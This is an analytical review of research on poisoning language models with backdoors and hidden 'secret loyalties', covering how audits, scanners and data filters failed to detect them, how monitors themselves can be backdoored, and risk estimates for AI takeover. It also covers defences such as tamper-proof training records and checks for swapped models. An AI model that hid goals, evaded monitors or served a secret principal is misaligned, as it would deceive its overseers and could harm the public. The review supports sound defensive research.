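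Larger size doesn't seem to protect a model from data poisoning. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets in which up to 2% of the examples were poisoned, and the larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster. Gemma 2 was an exception, as its larger models seemed more resistant. The evidence that larger models learn a backdoor like the one in *Sleeper Agents* faster was suggestive but inconclusive.

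Some attempts to install a backdoor fail for no obvious reason. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) installed several backdoors in six models. A backdoor that made answers harshly negative worked at least 70% of the time in four of the models, but less than 10% of the time in the other two, including the largest of the six. An attacker who can't test the finished model wouldn't know which result to expect.

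### Finding a backdoor

*ToxScreen* mainly tests defenders, using about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data, a clean copy of the model or the trigger. An outside auditor could easily be in this position.

In the most successful method, researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to a set of test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In one model where it ranked first, 97% of the random tokens also produced the bad behaviour, so the ranking there was not evidence that the method worked. The researchers had also put the trigger on the list themselves, but a defender wouldn't know it. A defender could test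 each token in a model's vocabulary individually, but testing phrases would be much harder, because 24,000 tokens make 576 million two-token phrases.

More elaborate searches never found the trigger, only ordinary jailbreaks that also work on many models nobody has tampered with. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also found that some poisoned models were unusually easy to jailbreak, and that some scored up to 10% differently on a standard test of truthfulness. A defender could take either as a sign that something was wrong, even without finding the trigger.

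Another approach relies on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. The Trigger-in-the-Haystack scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues presented in 2026, has a model generate text freely and searches the output for the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this idea on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples of the model's output was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have activated it. Such a scanner may do better when the trigger is a short fixed phrase, which a model can memorise word for word.

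Auditors who look inside the model may do better. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, and distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. This shows that a trigger leaves a clear trace inside these models. But the triggers were already known, and an auditor would still have to find an unknown one.

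Simpler measurements of internal activity have also detected models like the one in *Sleeper Agents*. Lamerton and Roger note that nobody knows whether they would still work on a model trained to resist them.

### Slants and hidden preferences

Developers could give a model a political slant by accident. One of Bowen and colleagues' datasets simulates this happening at a company that trains a model on news without noticing that the articles about Joe Biden are hostile. At most 100 of the 5,000 examples were slanted, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all became significantly biased. OpenAI's automated checks blocked a fourth model, GPT-4o mini, after training.

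A person reading that dataset could have spotted the hostile articles, but reading the data would not reveal subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preferences from seemingly unrelated data. For example, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on strings of numbers written by a model that liked owls, and the new model came to like owls too. The preference hardly transferred when they trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, which has a different base model.

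Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, got around this limit. They instructed a "teacher" model, Google's Gemma 3, to like a particular person, country or religion and to give short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer that seemed to mention or favour the target. Models from other companies still picked up the preference when trained on the remaining answers. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourite person, country or religion. Models trained on answers from a teacher without those instructions almost never named it.

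| Target | After removing a random 10% of the answers | After a filter that knew about the attack | After another model reworded every answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The filter, another AI model, never flagged more than 6% of the answers, even with information about how the attack worked and which target the data favoured. None of the 11 defences applied to the data consistently stopped the attack.

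The attacker in these experiments supplied the whole dataset. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. This method therefore probably wouldn't work for somebody who can add only a few documents to the web, but it could work for somebody who supplies an entire post-training dataset. A loyal model could be in that position once AI models write most of their successors' training data.

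The results also varied in ways that an attacker would find hard to predict. Qwen3 14B scored 96% for liking Reagan but only 12% for liking Catholicism, while a Gemma 4 model scored 6% for Reagan and 38% for Catholicism.

The simplest audit, which asked a model direct questions such as what its favourite thing was, worked rather well on the pro-Reagan models. An AI judge flagged them as suspicious every time, though it also flagged an untouched model 30% of the time. The audits did much worse when the researchers made the preference conditional, so that a model favoured Catholicism mainly when somebody mentioned Reagan. Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, could barely distinguish either kind of model from a clean one.

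A model can also learn a trigger and a response that appear nowhere in its training data. Jan Betley and colleagues called such cases inductive backdoors in 2025. In one experiment, a model learned harmless-looking facts about Adolf Hitler's life and then answered as Hitler, but only when a request used a certain format. Banerjee and Aarne cite this as a sign that attackers will keep finding new ways to poison data. But when Draganov and colleagues tried their filters on the Hitler data, both a word-count filter and an AI judge told about the attack caught every poisoned example.

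All of these are far from strategic loyalty. Kwon points out that a *Phantom Transfer* model names the United Kingdom when asked for its favourite country, while a loyal model would have to work out how to help the United Kingdom, judge the risk of getting caught, and try to pass its loyalty on. A secretly loyal model would also have to act without being asked and hide its loyalty when questioned, whereas the *Phantom Transfer* model reveals its preference to anyone who asks and isn't known to act on it otherwise.

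### A narrow loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to be secretly loyal to a politician (Emmanuel Macron, according to the paper's forum version). The training data was about 60,000 invented conversations. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models encouraged drastic action, such as sabotage or political violence. Otherwise, they behaved like normal assistants.

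In new conversations that met the conditions, models of all three sizes showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They behaved normally in at least 97.5% of conversations where the user's situation didn't match the conditions, and in at least 99% where the user favoured a different politician.

That precision is evidence for the first of Banerjee's two assumptions, that somebody can train a chosen disposition into a model without also teaching it something broader. A comparison model with simpler training was less precise. It also acted for the wrong politician in 19 of 100 conversations, although the researchers think 13 is nearer the truth because the AI judge tended to report loyalty where there was none. The mistakes clustered around politicians similar to the principal. *ToxScreen* describes a similar case, in which a backdoor for phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump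 and Barack Obama. An attacker who didn't guard against this would get a model that misbehaved for a whole group of politicians, and would be easier to catch.

Lamerton and Roger tested whether auditors given different amounts of information could find the loyalty. The auditors could use the model but not look inside it. They had five fixed tests, which included asking about the loyalty directly and writing the start of the model's answer to try to get it to reveal the loyalty. Each test produced 30 responses from each model.

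Auditors who didn't know the principal found nothing in any test on any model, even when they knew that the model had a secret loyalty and what kind of user activated it. Once they knew the principal, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 10% of responses from the smallest and largest models and 17% of those from the middle one. Most of the other tests still found little or nothing.

An auditor can improve on a rate of 17% by asking more than once. If each answer has a 10% chance of revealing the loyalty, 30 questions will expose it about 96% of the time. Asking 30 questions about each of the 25 or so most plausible principals would take only about 750 answers, although people would have to check the suspicious ones by hand, as Lamerton and Roger did. This might well catch an attacker whose methods are as unsophisticated as those in these experiments.

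Auditing would be less reliable against a loyalty if the attacker had diluted the poisoned training data with ordinary data. The researchers trained three more models on mixtures that were 3% to 12.5% poisoned, keeping the amount of poisoned data roughly constant. These models still showed the loyalty in 55% to 65% of suitable conversations. But even auditors who knew the principal never got more than one revealing response in 30, and they got none from the model trained on the most diluted data.

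Petri did no better than the fixed tests until it was given both the principal and the conditions. It then brought out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of such conversations before anyone had tampered with it. Small models comply readily, which makes it hard to judge their loyalties from their behaviour.

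Checking the training data worked better. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate how worrying 100 random conversations from each mixture were. At 12.5% poison, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25% poison, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three. These counts are very small, but a single poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation.

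The method would be harder to use on a real training set. About 2% of the harmless conversations got the highest rating, which would mean about 20,000 false alarms per million. The poisoned conversations here were also easy to recognise, since many showed an assistant encouraging violence. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that an attacker might hide the loyalty in innocent-looking data, as in *Phantom Transfer*. None of these studies has shown that such data can teach a model anything as complicated as their models' behaviour.

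The experiment is weak evidence about the loyalties that Banerjee worries about most. The models waited for an unusual kind of user and didn't look for other ways to help the principal. They had no plan for gaining power and didn't try to influence another model's training. Their loyalty was also unreliable. Even when Petri was given full information and used to try to bring out the loyalty in the diluted models, it succeeded in at most 3% of conversations. An attacker would want a much more dependable loyalty, though Lamerton and Roger think better training data could produce one.

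### Newer work on loyalties

Several newer projects focus on detection. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours for auditors to practise on. Some of the models have secret geopolitical loyalties. None of the 56 confesses to its behaviour when asked directly, so they are a better test of an auditor than the *Phantom Transfer* models, which gave themselves away.

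*A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, written by a participant, describes a weekend hackathon on secret loyalties that Apart Research held in July 2026. *LoyalLens*, a small open-source project, compares the internal activity of a loyal model with that of a similar model without the loyalty. It then tries to measure whether the principal gives the model a reason to act or is merely something the model likes. This is the right distinction to measure because models acquire preferences easily, but other researchers would need to test the method before anyone relied on it.

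An attacker might also tamper with the systems that monitor a model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon, Lamerton et al.) cites work by Bowers and colleagues (2026), who needed only 32 poisoned examples to put a backdoor in a classifier, a separate model that screens for harmful content. The classifier remained nearly as hard to fool in other ways, so testers trying to break it in ordinary ways would probably have missed the backdoor. An auditor who cleared the main model could still be relying on a compromised monitor.

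### Whether a loyalty is harder to install than a backdoor

How much we can learn from these experiments depends partly on whether a loyalty is a different kind of thing from a backdoor, which is disputed. Kwon's distinction between giving a model a goal and giving it a behaviour matters for detection because many tools for finding backdoors look for a shortcut, a small change to the input that reliably flips the model's behaviour. A model whose goal determines when it acts may not have one.

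Kwon thinks defenders could look for other signs. A loyal model has to treat its principal differently from everyone else and consider whether to act, even when it decides not to. Either might leave traces in the model's reasoning or internal activity. Those traces may not get easier to read, because frontier models became harder to monitor during 2026 as they learned to solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

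Kwon expects a loyalty to take more poisoned data, and expects that data to look more suspicious because it has to identify the principal and show the model what counts as helping.

A commenter on Kwon's post strongly disagreed. The commenter argued that a prompt telling a model it is secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party doesn't have to explain what the party is, what it wants or how a secret supporter would behave, because the model has already learned these things. Its training data also includes many people with hidden agendas, such as propagandists, advertisers and disloyal employees. The commenter therefore expects that a fairly small amount of training would be enough to attach this familiar pattern to a trigger and a principal, much as Betley and colleagues did with Hitler.

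Kwon conceded that the original post had been imprecise about what the model needs to learn. Kwon thinks the hard part is getting the model to pursue the principal's interests as a lasting goal. A model that an attacker has trained to give forbidden advice to users who want to help the Communist Party might still do nothing for the party when writing software for an American drone. Playing Hitler on request is also much less demanding than working out a strategy for somebody and sticking to it.

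The commenter is probably right about what the model knows, at least when the principal is well known. But a person can know what a foreign spy would do without becoming one, and knowledge doesn't explain why a little training would change what a model does across thousands of unrelated tasks. The commenter said they were unsure and suggested doing the training to find out.

For comparison, Lamerton and Roger gave their 7-billion-parameter model a basic backdoor, which made it declare its love for the principal after a set phrase. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000 to reach 70%. This difference of more than 65 times fits Kwon's prediction, but it may have little to do with loyalty. The backdoor required the model to repeat a sentence, while the loyalty required it to handle long conversations differently depending on the user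 and the politician. A complicated behaviour that served nobody might have needed just as many examples.

In a footnote, Banerjee and Aarne attribute the difference between a crude bias and scheming mainly to the model's capability. If they are right, poison that produces a crude bias today could produce scheming in a stronger model, and experiments on small models would underestimate the danger. Lamerton and Roger's models don't show such a trend, since the loyalty reached about 70% at every size. But the largest had only 32 billion parameters, and larger models may have learned faster and ended up at the same level. In another footnote, Banerjee and Aarne say it is unclear whether poisoning pre-training data could instil a sophisticated loyalty, because the attacker may need more precise control than that method allows.

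Each view has different consequences for the claim that secret loyalties have the clearest path to catastrophe:

- If Kwon is right, the path may be clear but harder to start on. Mostly insiders and states could supply enough data, and a company that checked its data carefully would have a good chance of stopping them.
- If the commenter is right, installing a loyalty is about as cheap as installing a backdoor. That strengthens the case for worrying about loyalties, but it also means that anyone who can plant a backdoor in a capable model could plant a loyalty instead, so ranking the two as separate threats would make less sense.
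- If Banerjee and Aarne are right, the danger will grow as models become more capable, even if attackers learn nothing new.

Researchers could test these views by training models of increasing ability on the same poisoned data, then checking whether the stronger ones begin to help the principal in ways the data never showed them. The agenda by Kwon, Lamerton and their co-authors lists as open the closely related question of whether anyone can build a model that judges for itself when to act or chooses its own way to help. Anyone who built one would also have learned how to carry out the attack. In a discussion of the agenda, one of its authors suggested building such models and publishing what researchers learn from studying them, but not how to make them.

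## Weighing the chains and choosing what to defend first

We can compare the four chains by giving each link a probability, assuming the earlier links have happened, and multiplying the probabilities within each chain. Nobody has measured most of these probabilities, and every figure in this comparison is chosen only to illustrate the method.

| Chain | Its own links | Later links | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
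| Self-interested AI | Training produces a goal that great power would serve (20%); the AI hides it (30%) | AI gets enough ability and access (50%); it takes power (40%); the power lasts (50%) | 0.6% |
| Loyal AI | Somebody who wants to rule tries to install a loyalty (20%); it works as intended (30%); it stays hidden (30%) | The same three links | 0.18% |
| Basic backdoor | Somebody puts one in a widely used model (50%); it passes the tests (50%); the trigger reaches important targets (30%) | Attackers gain control of vital systems (20%); they turn that into catastrophe (2%) | 0.03% |
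| Ideological bias | A widely used model has a slant (90%); people keep using it (80%) | The slant changes a momentous decision or election (10%); that ends in catastrophe (0.2%) | 0.014% |

The self-interested AI and the loyal AI have the same last three links, which multiply to 10%. When we divide one total by the other, that 10% cancels:

(0.20 × 0.30 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.10) = 0.06 ÷ 0.018 ≈ 3.3

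Someone who thinks it would be ten times harder for an AI to take over a country would therefore divide both totals by ten, and their ratio would stay the same. The ratio depends on how likely a dangerous goal is to arise by accident and stay hidden, compared with how likely somebody is to try to install a loyalty, succeed and keep it hidden. If installing and hiding a loyalty each had a 60% chance of working, the loyal AI would become the likelier threat once the chance of an attempt passed 17%.

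Experiments can help estimate some of these numbers. Lamerton and Roger's models are evidence that a narrow loyalty can work roughly as intended, at least in small models. But no experiment on models can show how many executives or governments would try to instill one, which matters just as much.

The cancellation is only approximate, because a principal can order people to give the AI access and may also forbid the AI from using some methods. If a principal's help doubled the chance that the AI got what it needed and took power, the ratio would fall from 3.3 to 1.7.

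The links that cancel out here still matter when we compare a loyal AI with a backdoor. If an AI with enough access had a 4% chance of taking power instead of 40%, the loyal AI's total would fall to 0.018%, below the backdoor's 0.03%. Ranking loyalties above backdoors therefore requires some confidence that an AI could take over.

### Changing one link at a time

Doubling any link's value doubles the total for its chain, so the links that matter most are those whose values we know least. The next table changes one link at a time and holds the others fixed.

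| Link | Range tried | Total for the chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training produces a dangerous goal | 2% to 60% | 0.06% to 1.8% |
| Somebody tries to install a loyalty | 5% to 60% | 0.045% to 0.54% |
| The loyalty works as intended | 5% to 90% | 0.03% to 0.54% |
| Attackers turn control of vital systems into catastrophe | 0.1% to 20% | 0.0015% to 0.3% |
| A decision that the slant changed ends in catastrophe | 0.01% to 2% | 0.0007% to 0.14% |

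The ranges overlap so much that the ranking of the chains is uncertain. A backdoor would pose as much risk as a loyal AI if attackers who controlled vital systems had a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 2%. Past attacks on software suggest the chance is low, but none of those attackers controlled a country's banks, power grid and army at once.

### Why multiplying can mislead

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. As *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each. Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had passed four of them by late March 2016. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put the chance at about 75%.

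The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy and identified three errors in it. People forget to ask how likely a late stage is once all the earlier ones have happened. They leave out other ways of reaching the same outcome. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

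Each error could affect the comparison above. The 2% for the backdoor's last link has to apply to a world where attackers already control vital systems. Defenders in that world have failed repeatedly, so they may be worse at recovering than they seem today. Adding links can also lower an estimate without any new evidence. If we split "somebody tries to install a loyalty" into wanting to rule, having access and daring to act, and gave each a 50% chance, the 20% would become 12.5%. The loyal AI already has one more link than the self-interested AI, which may make it look less likely than it is.

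Not everyone accepts that this is a fallacy, and multiplying the probabilities does give the right answer if they are correct. One of the estimates Yudkowsky criticized was Jeff Kaufman's, of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed success at the earlier steps, and that the other routes people had suggested were much less likely. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters there used the method all the time.

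*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that correlation between the links is a bigger problem than missing routes. It uses Carlsmith's argument as an example. Someone who expects AI abilities to jump suddenly will probably think that alignment is hard and that a takeover would succeed, so learning that alignment is hard should also make a takeover seem more likely.

Correlation between the steps in a chain can greatly change the chain's total probability. Suppose a hidden loyalty has to get past an audit, a monitoring system and a later investigation. It has a 90% chance of passing each check if hidden goals are hard to detect, and a 10% chance if they are easy to detect. If we think the two cases are equally likely, the chance of passing any one check is 50%, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, nearly three times as much, because if the loyalty passes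 the first check, hidden goals are probably hard to detect, and it is then likely to pass the other two.

Unlisted routes would add to the totals. Six more routes from a backdoor to catastrophe, each as unlikely as the one in the table, would raise the backdoor's total above the loyal AI's. One known extra route is that an attacker could use a backdoor to create a loyal AI. If 2% of the backdoors that passed testing led to a loyal AI, and the last three links stayed at 10%, this route would add 0.05 percentage points, more than the original backdoor chain. It would also belong to the loyal AI's chain, so we could count it only once.

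An analyst can also list too many routes. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes how a long list of alternatives can make an event look too likely. Twenty vague stories about ideological bias aren't twenty separate risks if they all require the public to accept a dictator.

### Clear, likely and severe

Even if secret loyalties have the clearest chain to catastrophe, we would still need to estimate how likely that catastrophe is and how bad it would be. People can judge a detailed story more probable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less probable. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

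Banerjee's other two reasons, about detection and successor models, support the ranking better than clarity does, because they bear on how likely an attack is to succeed and how hard the harm would be to undo. Clarity instead helps defenders see which links to break.

We can decide which threat deserves more money by multiplying the probability of each harm by its size. Suppose a backdoor like the one in Banerjee's 2028 story has a 5% chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage, with no coup and no mass deaths, for an expected cost of $50 billion. A loyal AI with a 0.18% chance of taking over a country has the same expected cost if a takeover is as bad as losing about $28 trillion, roughly what the United States produces in a year. Most people would probably think permanent dictatorship is worse than that, so defending against the loyal AI would come first.

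That changes if the takeover is much less likely. If its probability is 0.0018%, the dictatorship would have to be as bad as losing almost a century of American output to outweigh the backdoor. Some people would still say it is that bad, particularly if they count future generations, but it would be reasonable to defend against the common harm first.

A small but certain harm can matter less than an unlikely catastrophe. If slanted answers cost society $1 billion a year for twenty years, the $20 billion total would still be less than the $50 billion expected loss from the loyal AI. When two threats would end equally badly, only their probabilities matter. A poorly understood threat with twenty independent routes to dictatorship, each with a 0.03% chance, would have about a 0.6% chance overall and should come before a well-understood threat with a 0.18% chance.

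### Davidson's three plans

Davidson's January note for Forethought sorts the research on catastrophic data poisoning by how good companies' security turns out to be.

| Plan | What AI companies do | Share of research effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Audit models, prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model, and keep tamper-proof records of all training data | About 40% |
| B | Audit models and prevent swaps | About 55% |
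| C | Only audit models | About 5% |

Davidson suspected that the leading companies were at Plan C. An attacker there doesn't need to poison any training data. It would probably be easier to take a separate copy of the model, train it to be loyal or give it a secret prompt, and replace the audited model with it.

Plan C gets only 5% of research effort, even though it leaves the highest risk, because machine-learning research can't stop a swap. Researchers could still build alarming examples, such as a model that passes national security information to a foreign government, to push companies towards better security. But a company at Plan C should fix the swapping problem before it spends much on subtler defences.

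Davidson thinks companies will probably have reached Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, since very capable AI could help them build the record-keeping systems. That is a reason to research Plan A, but research on Plan B is more urgent. Plan B is the most likely situation if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, and it leaves more risk for research to reduce, since defenders would already have a strong advantage under Plan A. Davidson doesn't think Plan B is enough in the long run, and would use it only while companies build Plan A.

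The research would be a contest in which a red team tries to poison a model and a blue team tries to detect the poisoning. When the red team wins, the blue team improves its methods, and if that fails, the researchers look for the cheapest extra security measure that would let the blue team win. For instance, the blue team might train ten passwords of its own into a model and then train them out, hoping that this also removes an attacker's unknown password. It might also train in a master password that overrides all the others. Nobody yet knows whether either would work on a capable model.

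The case for moving to Plan A depends little on the invented probabilities. Audits alone have done poorly against even narrow loyalties. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to tell companies' ordinary models from ones researchers had deliberately misaligned.

### Measures that break several chains

Some defences work against only one kind of compromised AI, while others work against most of them.

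| Measure | Self-interested AI | Loyal AI | Basic backdoor | Ideological bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamper-proof training records | Only if an AI alters its successor's data | Yes | Yes | Helps to trace the source |
| Checks against swapped models | Only if an AI makes the swap | Yes | Yes | Only if somebody swaps in a slanted model |
| Monitoring of models at work | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the harm is visible | Hardly |
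| Comparing several companies' models | Less, since all may share the problem | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Political bias tests | No | No | No | Yes |

The invented probabilities allow a rough comparison of defenses. Monitoring that halved the chance of an AI gaining enough access to seize power would reduce the risk across the self-interested and loyal chains by 0.39 percentage points. Training records that halved the chance of hiding a loyalty or a backdoor would reduce risk by about 0.1 points, and a perfect bias test that removed every slant would reduce it by only 0.014. Bias tests are cheap and worth running for other reasons, but they do little to prevent a takeover.

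Training records are useful partly because filters can't catch everything. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. If about 287,000 poisoned tokens are enough for a backdoor, as the 250-document experiments suggest, an attacker could beat the filter by supplying 287 million, which is only 0.00029% of the training text. A complete record lets the company return to the data after an audit raises a suspicion, or run that data through the finished model to look for triggers. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* calls monitoring the dataset a "primary line of defence".

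Banerjee and Aarne would keep the data in storage that nobody can overwrite and require more than one person to approve changes. The company would label each piece of AI-written data with the model that produced it, which should help investigators trace a loyalty passed down by subliminal learning. It would also occasionally plant known poison in the data to check that nobody has disabled the filters.

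Good records can't stop somebody from replacing the finished model. To guard against that, a company can calculate a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the approved weights, and regularly compare it with the hash of the model customers are using. This is much harder during training, because the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed version to compare. Saving everything needed to check each step would take an enormous amount of storage.

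Neither measure helps much against a self-interested AI whose goal arose in a training run that nobody tampered with. Monitoring does, but an attacker might compromise the monitor too. Forethought's research agenda therefore suggests that defenders may need monitors from an independent source.

### What Banerjee and Aarne want governments to do

One of *AI Integrity*'s four recommendations to the US government is to pay for regular mock attacks on AI companies. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' systems, while private security firms would try to poison models on separate test equipment. The programme would begin with one or two volunteers and might become compulsory by its third year for companies with large federal contracts. The precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks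 on American infrastructure and military networks. Its success helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology would also write voluntary security standards at three levels. The lowest would protect against about ten experienced attackers with up to $1 million, the middle one against about 100 people with up to $10 million, and the highest against 1,000 people working for years with nearly $1 billion. Banerjee and Aarne think the higher levels need more research before companies can meet them.

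A new centre would let AI companies and security agencies warn one another about attacks, including data poisoning. Companies might fear that sharing these details would break competition law, so the government would have to give them explicit legal protection. Government research agencies would also hire three programme managers to work on detecting compromised models, securing AI infrastructure, and safely using models that might be compromised.

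These proposals would work better against an attack by a foreign state or a lone employee than against one by a chief executive, who could decline to volunteer for the mock attacks and could choose which standards the company adopts. Government oversight is also an imperfect safeguard, since Banerjee's list of likely principals includes American officials. Outside auditors who answered to neither the company nor the president would help with both problems.

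### What companies and governments had adopted by late 2026

Among the leading companies, Anthropic has published the most direct work on swapped models. Its *Previous goals* explains the worry that sophisticated attackers might alter its models after training to serve the attackers' goals. By the end of September 2026, the company had a prototype running on the systems that serve its models to check whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. It also began cryptographically signing all text passed between its models internally to detect alterations. This has already caught one harmless fault.

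Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets January 1, 2027 as the target for complete, central records of all the company's critical AI development. AI would search the records for suspicious behaviour by employees, attackers or other AI systems. If the records cover all training data and nobody can alter them, they would bring the company close to Plan A. They would also be a valuable defence against an executive, provided no executive could switch the system off.

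In October Anthropic stopped routinely checking a sample of its post-training data against Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. The company said the checks had found nothing that its other reviews missed, and a later repeat found nothing either. These results are mildly reassuring about crude tampering, but they are only weak evidence against tampering that uses data as innocent-looking as that in *Phantom Transfer*.

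OpenAI has put more public emphasis on containing and monitoring its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes isolated environments for models in research, alignment tests and close monitoring for models that staff use, and protection against misuse after release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company now monitors all internal use of models with tools. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and says developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced reinforcement-learning run. These measures could catch a loyal AI when it acts, but they wouldn't necessarily show who made it loyal.

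People review very little of what the monitors check. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that the company's staff review at most about 0.0001% of what its agents do. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions go on to further review. People still make the major decisions about research and release, but the companies expect AI to be able to develop its successors without human help in 2027 or 2028.

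Governments have moved more slowly on tampering than on political bias. American agencies have rules against buying ideologically slanted AI, which address the least worrying of the four chains. California and the European Union have begun setting safety and security requirements for advanced AI, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company intends to meet them. In October, OpenAI used *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* to ask governments to require AI developers, and the companies that host their models, to secure the systems they control.

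Outsiders still can't easily tell which of Davidson's plans a company has reached. Pistillo and colleagues found that companies' reports on their use of AI in research are voluntary, irregular and based on their own measures. They want CAISSI, a US government centre for AI standards, to set a common minimum for what companies report, starting with how much reviewing and decision-making they have handed to AI. To cover tampering as well, a government could ask companies to report whether they keep tamper-proof training records and how often they check that the model in use is the one they approved.
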